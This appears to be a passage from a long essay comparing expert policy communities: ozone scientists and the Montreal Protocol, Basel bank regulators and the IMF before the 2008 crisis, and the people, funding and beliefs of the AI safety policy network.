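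The problem then seemed to shrink as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Meanwhile, other uses of CFCs kept growing.

Governments reached three agreements in five years. The table gives the main duties of industrial countries.

| Agreement | What it required |
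|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Cooperation on research, monitoring and information; no cuts |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | CFCs: a freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, a 20 per cent cut by mid-1993 and a 50 per cent cut by mid-1998. Halons (used in fire extinguishers): a freeze from 1992 |
| London revisions, June 1990 | CFCs: a 50 per cent cut by 1995, 85 per cent by 1997 and an end to production by 2000. Halons: an end by 2000, with exceptions for essential uses. Two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform: an end by 2000 and 2005 |

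Before Montreal, the United States had proposed eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the European Community had wanted little more than a freeze. The 50 per cent figure was a compromise and did not come from any model. The protocol gave developing countries ten more years to comply and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The London amendment added a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs.

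### Who persuaded whom

Haas's study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), draws on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and on files from the State Department and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). He describes a community of atmospheric scientists and policymakers who shared their concern. Its members accepted Molina and Rowland's hypothesis and thought governments should act before the damage was certain.

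Several members of the ozone community held posts that let them shape the negotiations. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian plant scientist, ran UNEP, which convened the talks. Robert Watson, a chemist at NASA, organised the main scientific assessments. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared the case for deep cuts, and the diplomat Richard Benedick led the American delegation. Haas found that the community's methods ranged from persuading individuals to the "capture of various decision-making channels". In April 1987, for example, UNEP had modellers from several countries compare their forecasts for the rival proposals, which made it harder for a delegation to cite only the forecast it liked.

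Relations with opponents were poor. One scientist at a campaign group described the opponents to Haas as "Martians" with "a different standard of values". Haas blamed the tension on the opponents' inability to understand the research, but the remark suggests that the two sides also wanted different things.

Haas believed the community had its greatest effect on the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because their actions then changed everyone else's choices. A European minister who doubted the science still had to worry about American trade restrictions and a competitor that might soon sell substitutes.

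A comparison of countries partly supports Haas. In Europe, manufacturers had the access to policymakers that scientists had in Washington. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Benedick recalled that company executives often served on European delegations, and that his team once found an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Britain resisted strong controls until after its own expert panel, the Stratospheric Ozone Review Group, began to report in 1987. By autumn 1988 Margaret Thatcher had taken up the issue, and in March 1989 London hosted a conference that urged faster action.

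But these countries differed in more than their experts. American firms had already given up CFC sprays. Some US senators wanted controls even without a treaty, which gave DuPont a reason to seek rules that would also bind its foreign rivals. Benedick told Congress that the senators' bills had helped him in the talks. By the time Thatcher changed course, the British producer ICI was developing its own substitutes. The timing of the European Community's rotating presidency also helped. Its past, present and next holders drafted the Community's position, and Britain left that group shortly before the final session in Montreal.

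### The hole that no model predicted

One of Jonathan Shanklin's first jobs as a young physicist at the British Antarctic Survey was checking and correcting the ozone data from Antarctica, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. In October 1983 he wrote to NASA that readings at the Halley Bay station had fallen to around 200 Dobson units. He asked whether satellites could confirm this, and whether a volcanic eruption in Mexico the year before might have caused it. The letter went to a NASA centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there told the satellite team.

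Shanklin and his colleagues Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner published their findings in *Nature* in May 1985. Ozone over Halley in September and October was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. The forecast of 1 per cent per decade is not directly comparable, since it covered the whole planet year-round, but the models had not predicted anything unusual over Antarctica. They also underestimated ozone loss elsewhere. Benedick told the Senate that the models had predicted no global depletion for at least twenty years at existing emissions. In March 1988 a NASA-led review, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969.

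The modellers had left out reactions on the surface of clouds. In their calculations, most chlorine soon ended up in two stable compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which barely react with each other as gases. But in the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, and the two compounds react quickly on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms. These destroy ozone through a different cycle, in which chlorine monoxide molecules react with each other instead of with loose oxygen atoms. The damage can therefore happen much lower down, where most of the ozone is.

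In 1986 Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that chemical reactions on cloud particles caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Other scientists attributed it to upward-moving air or the solar cycle. In August and September 1987 NASA flew instruments into the hole and found that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose. The preliminary results came out about two weeks after countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

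Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, report that NASA's software flagged extreme ozone values rather than discarding them. Their account differs from the popular story, which Benedick repeated to the Senate, that NASA had the evidence all along but had programmed its computers to throw it away. The software estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's readings with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range. Processing ran months late, so the team first saw the October 1983 data in June 1984, and they noticed the problem within hours.

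They then looked for ground station readings to check the satellite data against. The international archive didn't have the British data, but it had readings from the South Pole, which showed a normal level of about 300 units. These were wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. Good data arrived from the Pole that October and matched the satellite data. In December 1984 the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, and the British paper came out in between.

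The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt tracked down the summary in *What did NASA know?* (2017) and accepts Bhartia and McPeters's version, although they have reputations to defend and Farman said in an oral-history interview that nobody at NASA had been looking at the flagged data. Schmidt blames poor communication between groups of researchers. A Japanese scientist had also reported low Antarctic readings at a conference in 1984 and attracted little notice. Andersen and colleagues add that the scientists most involved in policy were not following Antarctic reports closely, because they did not expect anything to happen there.

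The correction came from a group that was outside the policy network and had kept one instrument running in the same place since the 1950s. NASA would probably have announced the hole within months anyway. It was delayed because it relied on a single trusted station whose readings were wrong, while a second record that would have exposed the mistake was in Cambridge.

### Brokers, manufacturers and panels

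When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not agreed on what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and models predicted little damage if CFC production was simply frozen. Scientific consensus alone can hardly explain why governments agreed to cut CFCs by 50 per cent. This problem is central to *Ozone Discourses* (1994), by the political scientist Karen Litfin. She gives much of the credit to "knowledge brokers", the officials and advisers who translate research for policymakers and choose how to frame it.

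The brokers at the EPA shifted attention from forecasts of ozone to the amount of chlorine in the air. If a gas lasts about a century, roughly 1 per cent of it breaks down each year. If the atmosphere holds 8 million tonnes of that gas and the world emits 400,000 tonnes a year, only 80,000 tonnes disappear, so the total keeps climbing even if emissions are frozen. Emissions have to fall by 80 per cent to hold it steady. For CFCs, the EPA estimated that the cut had to be about 85 per cent. A freeze therefore looked inadequate whichever ozone model was right. The negotiators officially disregarded the ozone hole, but Litfin thinks it made the warnings about chlorine much more frightening.

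Litfin's account fits Montreal better than Haas's does, though the two overlap because Haas included some of the same officials in the epistemic community. They disagree about whether shared causal beliefs led to the policy. Litfin points out that many researchers accepted the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone but declined to recommend any particular cut in CFCs.

In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner focuses more on what happened after 1987. He argues that manufacturers had "technological power" because governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves and so depended on companies to learn what was feasible. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It revived the programme in 1986, the year it broke with the rest of the industry and supported an international limit on the growth of CFCs.

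DuPont's second change of position is the best test of these accounts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the company would not stop making CFCs. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would aim for a complete phase-out. No new substitute appeared in those twenty days, so the report is by far the most likely reason for the timing. DuPont's own atmospheric scientist, Mack McFarland, had served on the panel. The company had also publicly promised since 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health.

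Falkner objects that the report was inconclusive and recommended no particular policy. Most industries that used CFCs went on defending the Montreal limits after it came out, and he is right that DuPont could have done the same. DuPont led the research on substitutes and hoped that moving first would let it help design an "orderly" phase-out. Haas therefore better explains when the decision was made, while Falkner explains why DuPont was the company that made it. Falkner is also persuasive on Hoechst, the German producer, which earned only about 0.5 per cent of its turnover from CFCs and did not think them worth the bad publicity.

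Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives most weight to formal assessments. For a decade after 1974, research papers failed to settle the policy argument, partly because each side could cite the ones that suited it. About 150 scientists then wrote a joint assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which was nearly 1,100 pages long and backed by UNEP, the European Commission and several American agencies. Governments could not easily dismiss it, and negotiations on cuts began the year it appeared.

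Parson's argument is even stronger for the years after Montreal. In 1988 Tolba organised four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. According to Andersen and colleagues, the panels published without political censorship, and the technology panel included engineers from companies and armed forces that were trying to give up CFCs. Stephen Andersen co-chaired that panel, so he had reason to praise it, but the engineers did know things that diplomats and atmospheric chemists could not have known. Electronics firms had insisted that they needed the solvent CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and chemical producers had warned that it would be the hardest CFC to replace. Then AT&T and a small supplier announced that a naturally derived cleaner would work. Falkner reports that world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

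The panels therefore help to explain why the London revisions covered so many more uses than producers had thought possible in 1987. They explain less about the decision to end CFC production, because the leading producers had already accepted that goal when the panels first reported in 1989. Formal assessment impressed Benedick enough that in the summer of 1987 he recommended an intergovernmental body on climate change in place of a small, largely self-selected group. Later assessments, including some on AI, are partly based on this model.

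### Substitutes that warmed the climate

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone. But HFCs trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

This failure differed from the missing clouds because the information was available. The climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, which gave an obvious reason to suspect their close chemical relatives. Falkner says that officials and companies in North America and Europe wanted "drop-in" substitutes on the market quickly and largely ignored warnings that these might need regulation too. The choice was defensible at first. HFC-134a replaced CFC-12, which is several times worse for the climate, so each replacement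 reduced warming. It became a problem because the world went on to buy so many refrigerators and air conditioners.

Hydrocarbons were an alternative to HFCs that did not harm ozone and did little harm to the climate. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a near-bankrupt East German firm to build ten refrigerators that used them, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States, and American manufacturers had already settled on HFCs and did not want to change.

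By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. That October, in Kigali, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut it, although HFCs do not deplete ozone. Industrial countries must reduce production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 per cent by the mid-2040s. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the 198 parties have ratified it and that world HFC production peaked in 2023. NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, estimates that these cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

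Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out CFCs five years after the discovery of the ozone hole, but they took about 26 years after HFC-134a first went on sale to agree on limits for HFCs. This was partly because the ozone experts' job was to protect ozone, and by that standard HFCs were a success. Global warming was handled under another treaty, with different experts.

### The recovery so far

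The 2022 assessment, the last published in full, projected that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared.

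A single year is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold Antarctic air. The hole would have been even larger without the treaty.

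The recovery dates may also depend on mistaken assumptions. The protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that their use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenged both assumptions in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. They project leakage of 3.6 per cent for the rest of the century if nothing changes. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, this could delay the recovery of ozone over the mid-latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

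Scientists find such errors by comparing countries' reports with measurements of the air. A similar gap exists for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties asked their scientific panel for more analysis of it. They also discussed new monitoring stations for regions that have few, mostly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

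## Bank regulators and economists before the 2008 financial crisis

Ozone scientists could discover their errors from instrument readings, even if the readings took time to reach the right people. Bank supervisors before 2008 relied mostly on records of loan losses, and the recent records came from unusually good years. Officials from a dozen rich countries had agreed how much capital banks must hold, and most of the world copied their rule, which treated home mortgages as much safer than ordinary loans. American house prices peaked in 2006, and by 2008 mortgage losses had helped cause the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

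### A rule written by twelve countries

A bank's capital is mainly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. If a bank funds $100 of loans with $92 of deposits and $8 from shareholders, it can lose $8 and still repay every depositor. Shareholders usually prefer less capital, because the same profit is then spread over less of their money. A government that requires more capital may put its own banks at a disadvantage abroad.

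The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision tried to solve both problems with a common minimum. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries had set up the committee at the end of 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt, a West German bank. Its members, who came from central banks and supervisory agencies, met three or four times a year at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks in Basel.

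The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), known as Basel I, required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Loans to governments of industrial countries generally had a weight of zero, loans to banks in those countries 20 per cent, home mortgages 50 per cent and loans to private companies 100 per cent. A bank therefore needed $8 of capital for a $100 company loan but only $4 for a $100 mortgage. The Committee acknowledged that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements". It gave mortgages a lower weight than company loans because mortgages had "a very low record of loss in most countries".

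The Basel Committee had no legal power over anyone. It sent its 1988 capital accord to supervisors worldwide and encouraged them to adopt it. According to the Committee's own history, virtually every country with active international banks did so. For a small country, copying a respected standard was easier than designing one.

The accord mainly addressed the risk that borrowers would not repay. Some Committee members also worried that when banks held one another's capital, trouble at one could spread rapidly to the rest. The Committee recorded the danger but let each country decide whether to discourage such holdings.

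### The capital behind $100 million of mortgages

Banks can also hold mortgages as securities. A lender pools thousands of loans and sells claims on the repayments. Junior investors take the first losses, so if their claims cover a tenth of the pool, senior investors lose nothing until losses pass 10 per cent. Private rating agencies judge how safe each claim is, and AAA is their highest grade.

Four US federal agencies, the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, tied the capital banks had to hold against these securities to the securities' ratings in a rule that took effect in January 2002. The weights below for rated securities come from FindLaw's *U. S. Bank Regulators Propose Revised Risk-Based Capital Rules*, which describes the proposal that led to the rule. The weight for mortgages held directly comes from National Mortgage News's *Basel Ia RBC proposal issued* and applies to most conforming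 loans, meaning those that meet standard lending criteria.

| $100 million held by an American bank in 2002 | Risk weight | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming mortgages held directly | 50% | $4 million |
| Mortgage securities rated AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Mortgage securities rated A | 50% | $4 million |
| Mortgage securities rated BBB | 100% | $8 million |

The 20 per cent weight made some sense because senior investors are better protected than someone who owns the whole loan. But a bank could sell its mortgages, buy top-rated securities made from similar ones, and need 60 per cent less capital. The $4 million that supported $100 million of mortgages would support $250 million of the securities. A separate limit on total borrowing, which ignored risk weights, partly restrained American banks from doing this, but most European banks had no such limit.

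The arrangement relied heavily on credit ratings. Senior investors lose money when many homeowners default together, and the rating agencies had to estimate the likelihood of this from years in which it had rarely happened. If a security fell from AAA to BBB, the capital required for it rose fivefold, probably when the bank could least afford it. The regulators themselves warned in 2001 that the risks of securitisation could be "less obvious and more complex than the risks of traditional lending".

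### Letting banks use their own models

Basel I was also crude in giving almost all loans to companies the same weight, so banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to a sound company as against the same loan to a shaky one (Federal Reserve, 2005). The Committee spent almost six years on a replacement, Basel II, and consulted banks extensively. It approved the text on 25 June 2004, and the Group of Ten's governors and heads of supervision endorsed it the next day.

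Basel II let large banks calculate the capital they needed for their loans partly from their own estimates, if their supervisors approved. Regulators had let banks use their own models for trading risks since the late 1990s. For mortgages, a bank estimated the share of borrowers who would default in an average year and the share of each loan it would lose in a default. A formula converted these estimates into the expected loss in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years.

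Suppose a bank estimates that 1 per cent of its mortgage borrowers will default within a year and that it will lose 20 per cent of the loan when one does. It then needs about $2 million of capital for $100 million of mortgages. If it lowers the default estimate to 0.5 per cent after a run of good years, it needs only about $1.25 million, although the borrowers and their houses are the same. The rules required banks to use long-run averages but let them base these on as little as five years of data. In 2006, the previous five years included no national fall in house prices in either the United States or Britain.

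Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, got permission to use its own models at the end of June 2007. Its mortgages had carried the 50 per cent risk weight, and the models produced a much lower one. The bank expected to have spare capital, so it raised its dividend in July. But it had funded most of its lending in financial markets, which froze in August. The Bank of England announced emergency support on 14 September, depositors queued to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

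Northern Rock ran out of cash while it still met its capital requirement. Neither version of the accord set a minimum for cash and easily sold assets, and the Committee added one only after the crisis. So the bank's failure is stronger evidence that the rules needed such a minimum than that they gave mortgages the wrong weight.

Basel II also can't explain much of what went wrong at American commercial banks. The agencies published their final version, *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007), on 7 December, when the crisis was already under way. A trial calculation in 2005 had suggested that the new approach would cut the required capital of a typical large American bank by about a quarter, and the FDIC, which insures deposits, fought for safeguards. Disagreement between regulators delayed a rule that would have reduced the banks' capital just before they needed it. Wall Street's big investment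 banks, which had a different regulator, had already adopted a version of the Basel II approach.

### What the IMF told governments

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) could have provided a second opinion, because it regularly reviews its members' economies, warns them of dangers, and had no banks of its own to protect. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011), which works separately from the Fund's management, examined the warnings the Fund gave between 2004 and 2007. For *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a team led by Lamdany and Wagner (2011) compared internal and published documents and interviewed staff, board members and national officials. The team asked whether the Fund had noticed the growing risks, and did not expect it to have predicted the date of the crisis.

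The International Monetary Fund's main messages were optimistic until the crisis had begun. In April 2007 it forecast that "world growth will continue to be strong". In its report on the United States that year, it praised lightly supervised financial firms as "laboratories of innovation". It encouraged other countries to follow the American approach, telling Canada that its conservative banks earned lower returns than American ones. Iceland's banks had grown from about 100 per cent of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000 per cent, yet in 2007 the Fund called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable".

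The Fund's twice-yearly report on financial stability did include some warnings, but it didn't estimate how bad things might get. In a survey, almost half of respondents in departments that advise individual countries said they seldom or never used the report. A 2006 review of Britain mentioned banks' growing reliance on market funding, which later brought down Northern Rock, but still concluded that "the financial sector is well regulated". The United States refused repeated requests for a similar review.

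The IMF Independent Evaluation Office blamed the Fund's failure to warn of the crisis on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to share assumptions without questioning them. The Fund's staff were mostly macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. Cross argued that cohesion makes experts more persuasive, but at the Fund it also seems to have made them less inclined to question their own views.

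The evaluators also diagnosed "intellectual capture". The Fund's staff were impressed by the reputation of the big central banks, which had more data and many economists, and were uncomfortable contradicting them. The Fund's views on American finance typically matched those of the Federal Reserve, so both missed the same risks. A finance minister who heard the same reassurance from both might have thought the two opinions were independent, though the Fund had largely borrowed its view from the Federal Reserve.

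Several senior staff also said that strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career", and some doubted that management would support them against a powerful government. Since 2001 the Fund had run a regular exercise to find countries vulnerable to a crisis, but it covered only emerging economies. Some senior officials said it would have been uncomfortable to tell rich countries that they were on the list.

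The Fund's managing director called the failure "a humbling fact" and broadly accepted the recommendations. IMF staff (2011) were more combative in their response. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" and said they had arguably considered contrary views and judged them wrongly. They noted that most financial experts of every background had missed the crisis, while the few who saw it coming were mostly economists with doctorates from American and British universities. Hiring a more varied staff might therefore not have helped. They also warned that a Fund rewarded for raising alarms would raise many false ones, and governments would stop listening.

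The staff are right that "groupthink" explains little by itself, and the evaluation contains evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. Most internal reviewers, the management and many board members were unconvinced when the 2006 stability report concluded that financial innovation had made banks more resilient. Their doubts did not change the Fund's message. Under its procedure for producing reports, comments from other departments often arrived after a draft's conclusions were settled.

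The two sides also disagreed about data. The staff said they could not see who held the risky securities, so they could not tell whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it. This is a fair point, but the Fund had praised securitisation for spreading risk despite the same gap in the data. In 2009 the staff applied a new vulnerability test to data available in 2006, and the test rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk. That result is less impressive because the staff had designed the test after the crisis.

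After the crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) extended its vulnerability exercise to rich countries and made stability reviews mandatory for the most important financial centres. A later evaluation, summarised by the Evaluation Cooperation Group, found that many national officials thought the IMF's system for assessing risks had become too complex and still did not give clear warnings.

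### The people who did warn

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, gave one of the clearest warnings in August 2005, at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that finance increasingly rewarded managers for taking risks that paid well in most years and very badly in a few, and that low interest rates made this worse. He warned that if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another and cause a full-blown crisis, as they did two years later. In the discussion after the talk, the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite".

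The Fund put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument elsewhere, but his warning did not affect the Fund's work programme or its main reports. The most common explanation given to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office was that colleagues considered such a crisis very unlikely because they thought financial markets were inherently stable. Others said that people elsewhere in the Fund resented Rajan taking the lead on their subject. Nobody had clear responsibility for following up the warning.

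William White and Claudio Borio worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosted the Basel Committee. In a 2003 paper for the Jackson Hole conference, they argued that low inflation could hide inflated asset prices and a dangerous build-up of debt. Borio wanted supervisors to look at the whole financial system as well as at each bank, because a bank that sells assets to protect itself lowers the value of the assets other banks hold. He thought banks should build up capital in good years to use in bad ones.

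National officials later named White among the outsiders whose concerns they had not heeded, although he worked for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. *How Did Country Authorities View the IMF's Performance?*, a paper from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, quotes one official as telling the evaluators, "Neither we nor the IMF staff exercised imagination." White was also in the group that advised the evaluation, so the evaluators were probably easy to persuade that someone had seen the danger.

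The dissenters warned that debt was dangerous but could not say when it would cause a crisis, and every profitable year seemed to weaken their case. Their remedies would also have had immediate costs, since they involved raising interest rates while inflation was low or requiring banks to hold more capital while they were reporting record profits. Many central bankers, including Alan Greenspan at the Federal Reserve, thought it safer to deal with the damage after a bubble burst than to try to burst it themselves. The dissenters' ideas had more influence after the crash. The Basel III rules of 2010 included a capital buffer that supervisors can raise during a credit boom.

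### Expert belief, state power or lobbying

It is doubtful that the bank regulators were an epistemic community, and Kapstein (1992), in *Between power and purpose*, did not claim that they were. In the early 1980s, central bankers all feared that panic withdrawals from a single international bank could cause a worldwide disaster, but at first they had no agreed plan to prevent one. They shared a causal belief but lacked the common policy project that Haas's definition requires. Kapstein attributed the single capital standard to the power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain. The two countries announced a joint standard in January 1987, which gave banks elsewhere that wanted to do business in New York and London good reason to want their own governments involved.

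Kapstein's argument convincingly explains the 1988 agreement. It is less useful for the following two decades, when the Committee had a permanent home, a common technical language and a project its members had built together. By the time of Basel II, the Committee looked much more like an epistemic community, though its members still represented national agencies with banks to defend.

Another explanation is lobbying. The political scientist Ranjit Lall argued in *From failure to failure* (2012) that large international banks reached the Basel II negotiators early and won rules that favoured them, including permission to use their own models. Kevin Young's *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012) found that the banks had excellent access to the Basel Committee but that it often refused their requests.

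The official record contains examples of regulators accepting banks' requests and of regulators rejecting them. In 1988 banks strongly preferred a rule that favoured loans to a group of industrial countries over one that favoured only domestic loans, and the Basel Committee agreed. But it rejected requests that would have weakened its definition of capital. In the American consultation before 2002, most commenters liked the use of credit ratings but objected to tougher capital charges on the riskiest pieces that banks kept from their own securitisations. The regulators adopted the ratings, dropped one proposed charge and kept the main ones.

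Lobbying probably explains much of why Basel II favored large banks. It explains less well why the IMF was optimistic, or why many banks kept top-rated mortgage securities and lost heavily on them. Some bankers may have cared only about that year's bonus, but many seem to have believed what they told their regulators.

Countries under the same accord also had very different crises. No Canadian bank failed or needed government capital. Some Indian officials attributed their country's resilience partly to its conservative banks and gradual opening to foreign capital. Germany had no housing boom, but the German bank IKB needed a rescue in the summer of 2007 because of American mortgage securities. The IMF praised Spain for making its banks set aside extra reserves during the boom, but Spain still had to borrow from its European partners in 2012 to rescue them.

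These differences show that the accord did not force anyone into the mistake. It set a minimum and explicitly allowed governments to demand more. Canada did, limiting most banks' total assets to about twenty times their capital, however safe the assets were supposed to be. The Basel Committee added a similar limit after the crisis, by which time many investors no longer trusted the risk-weighted figures that banks reported.

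## The AI safety policy network: people, funding and beliefs

The AI safety policy network is a loose set of think tanks, research groups, funders and officials who advise governments mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. Its members know one another through shared employers, grants, offices and web forums. Unlike the Basel Committee, it has no secretariat, no fixed list of members and no text that all of them have approved. They plainly form a network, but it is harder to say whether they agree on enough to form an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

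### Organisations, money and careers

The oldest part of the network is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Yudkowsky came to argue that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably destroy them in pursuit of its own goals. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought a similar argument to a wide readership. Much of the network's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. The movement initially focused largely on charities that fight malaria and parasitic worms.

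In the United States the network now includes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Center for AI Safety, and METR, a non-profit that tests what the most capable models can do. RAND, whose strategists worried about surprise attack in the 1950s, also studies AI risk. Britain has the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In the European Union, The Future Society, SaferAI and the French Center for AI Safety do similar work. A rough tally in September 2025 came to about 1,100 full-time staff worldwide, some 500 of them in policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs. The network's boundaries are unclear. The tally included 50 officials at the European Commission's AI Office and the staff of the AI Now Institute in New York, which is better known for criticising the network.

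The network's dominant funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that the foundation directed more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023. That included $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $14 million for MIRI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the foundation's grants to groups working on transformative AI at more than $205 million between January 2024 and about the end of 2025. That is roughly three times the earlier yearly rate, if the two totals cover the same kinds of grant.

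In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the foundation, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, partly because few people who ought to understand the subject endorsed its mission. He had changed his mind by 2015, after Bostrom's book, an open letter on AI risk and informal conversations with researchers and investors. He had concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the dangers of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

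This matters for the theory because Haas's definition begins with recognised expertise. Atmospheric chemists had university posts and journals long before they had a policy to recommend. In AI safety, a donor who admitted knowing little about AI research helped decide who the experts were and then paid to increase their number.

The network does much of its recruiting through fellowships. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers with established researchers, and applications to it rose about twentyfold in three years. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The social scientist Jacob Metcalf, interviewed in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), said effective altruists were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but he gave no source.

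Some people have worked at several of the network's institutions. Jason Matheny founded the Georgetown centre in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, joined the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND in 2022. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, which began testing whether models could do dangerous things. Its testing project became METR, and by late 2025 Christiano was head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Transformer noted that he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

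Much like Christiano, the idea of testing models for dangerous abilities moved from a small non-profit into a government office, which is what Haas meant by institutionalisation. Officials might have adopted such testing without him, since governments already test cars and medicines, but they would have needed someone else to tell them which abilities to test for.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, signed by prominent scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. That September, as *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) recounts, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen echoed the statement in a speech to the European Parliament. Although a speech is not a law, this one shows that the network could reach the top of a government within four months.

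### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

The best-known study of the network is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton. Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to effective altruist causes. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a tightly clustered group interested in superintelligent machines, and wondered how sudden wealth would affect it. The community kept growing even after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt in November 2022 and his foundation dissolved.

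The team worked as ethnographers, studying how the community behaves in the places where it gathers. The abstract that Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, published for a talk by Ahmed lists four such sites:

1. Web forums and career advice, which draw in students and tell them which jobs would do the most good.
2. Forecasting, which turns opinions about when powerful AI will arrive into numbers that other people can cite.
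3. Safety research, much of which members post on their own forums.
4. Prize competitions, which pay outsiders to work on the community's questions.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into a single epistemic community, in which moral convictions and claims to knowledge support each other. Its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so they could count on being heard. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for a research code of conduct, draws on the study to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that its members risk all thinking alike.

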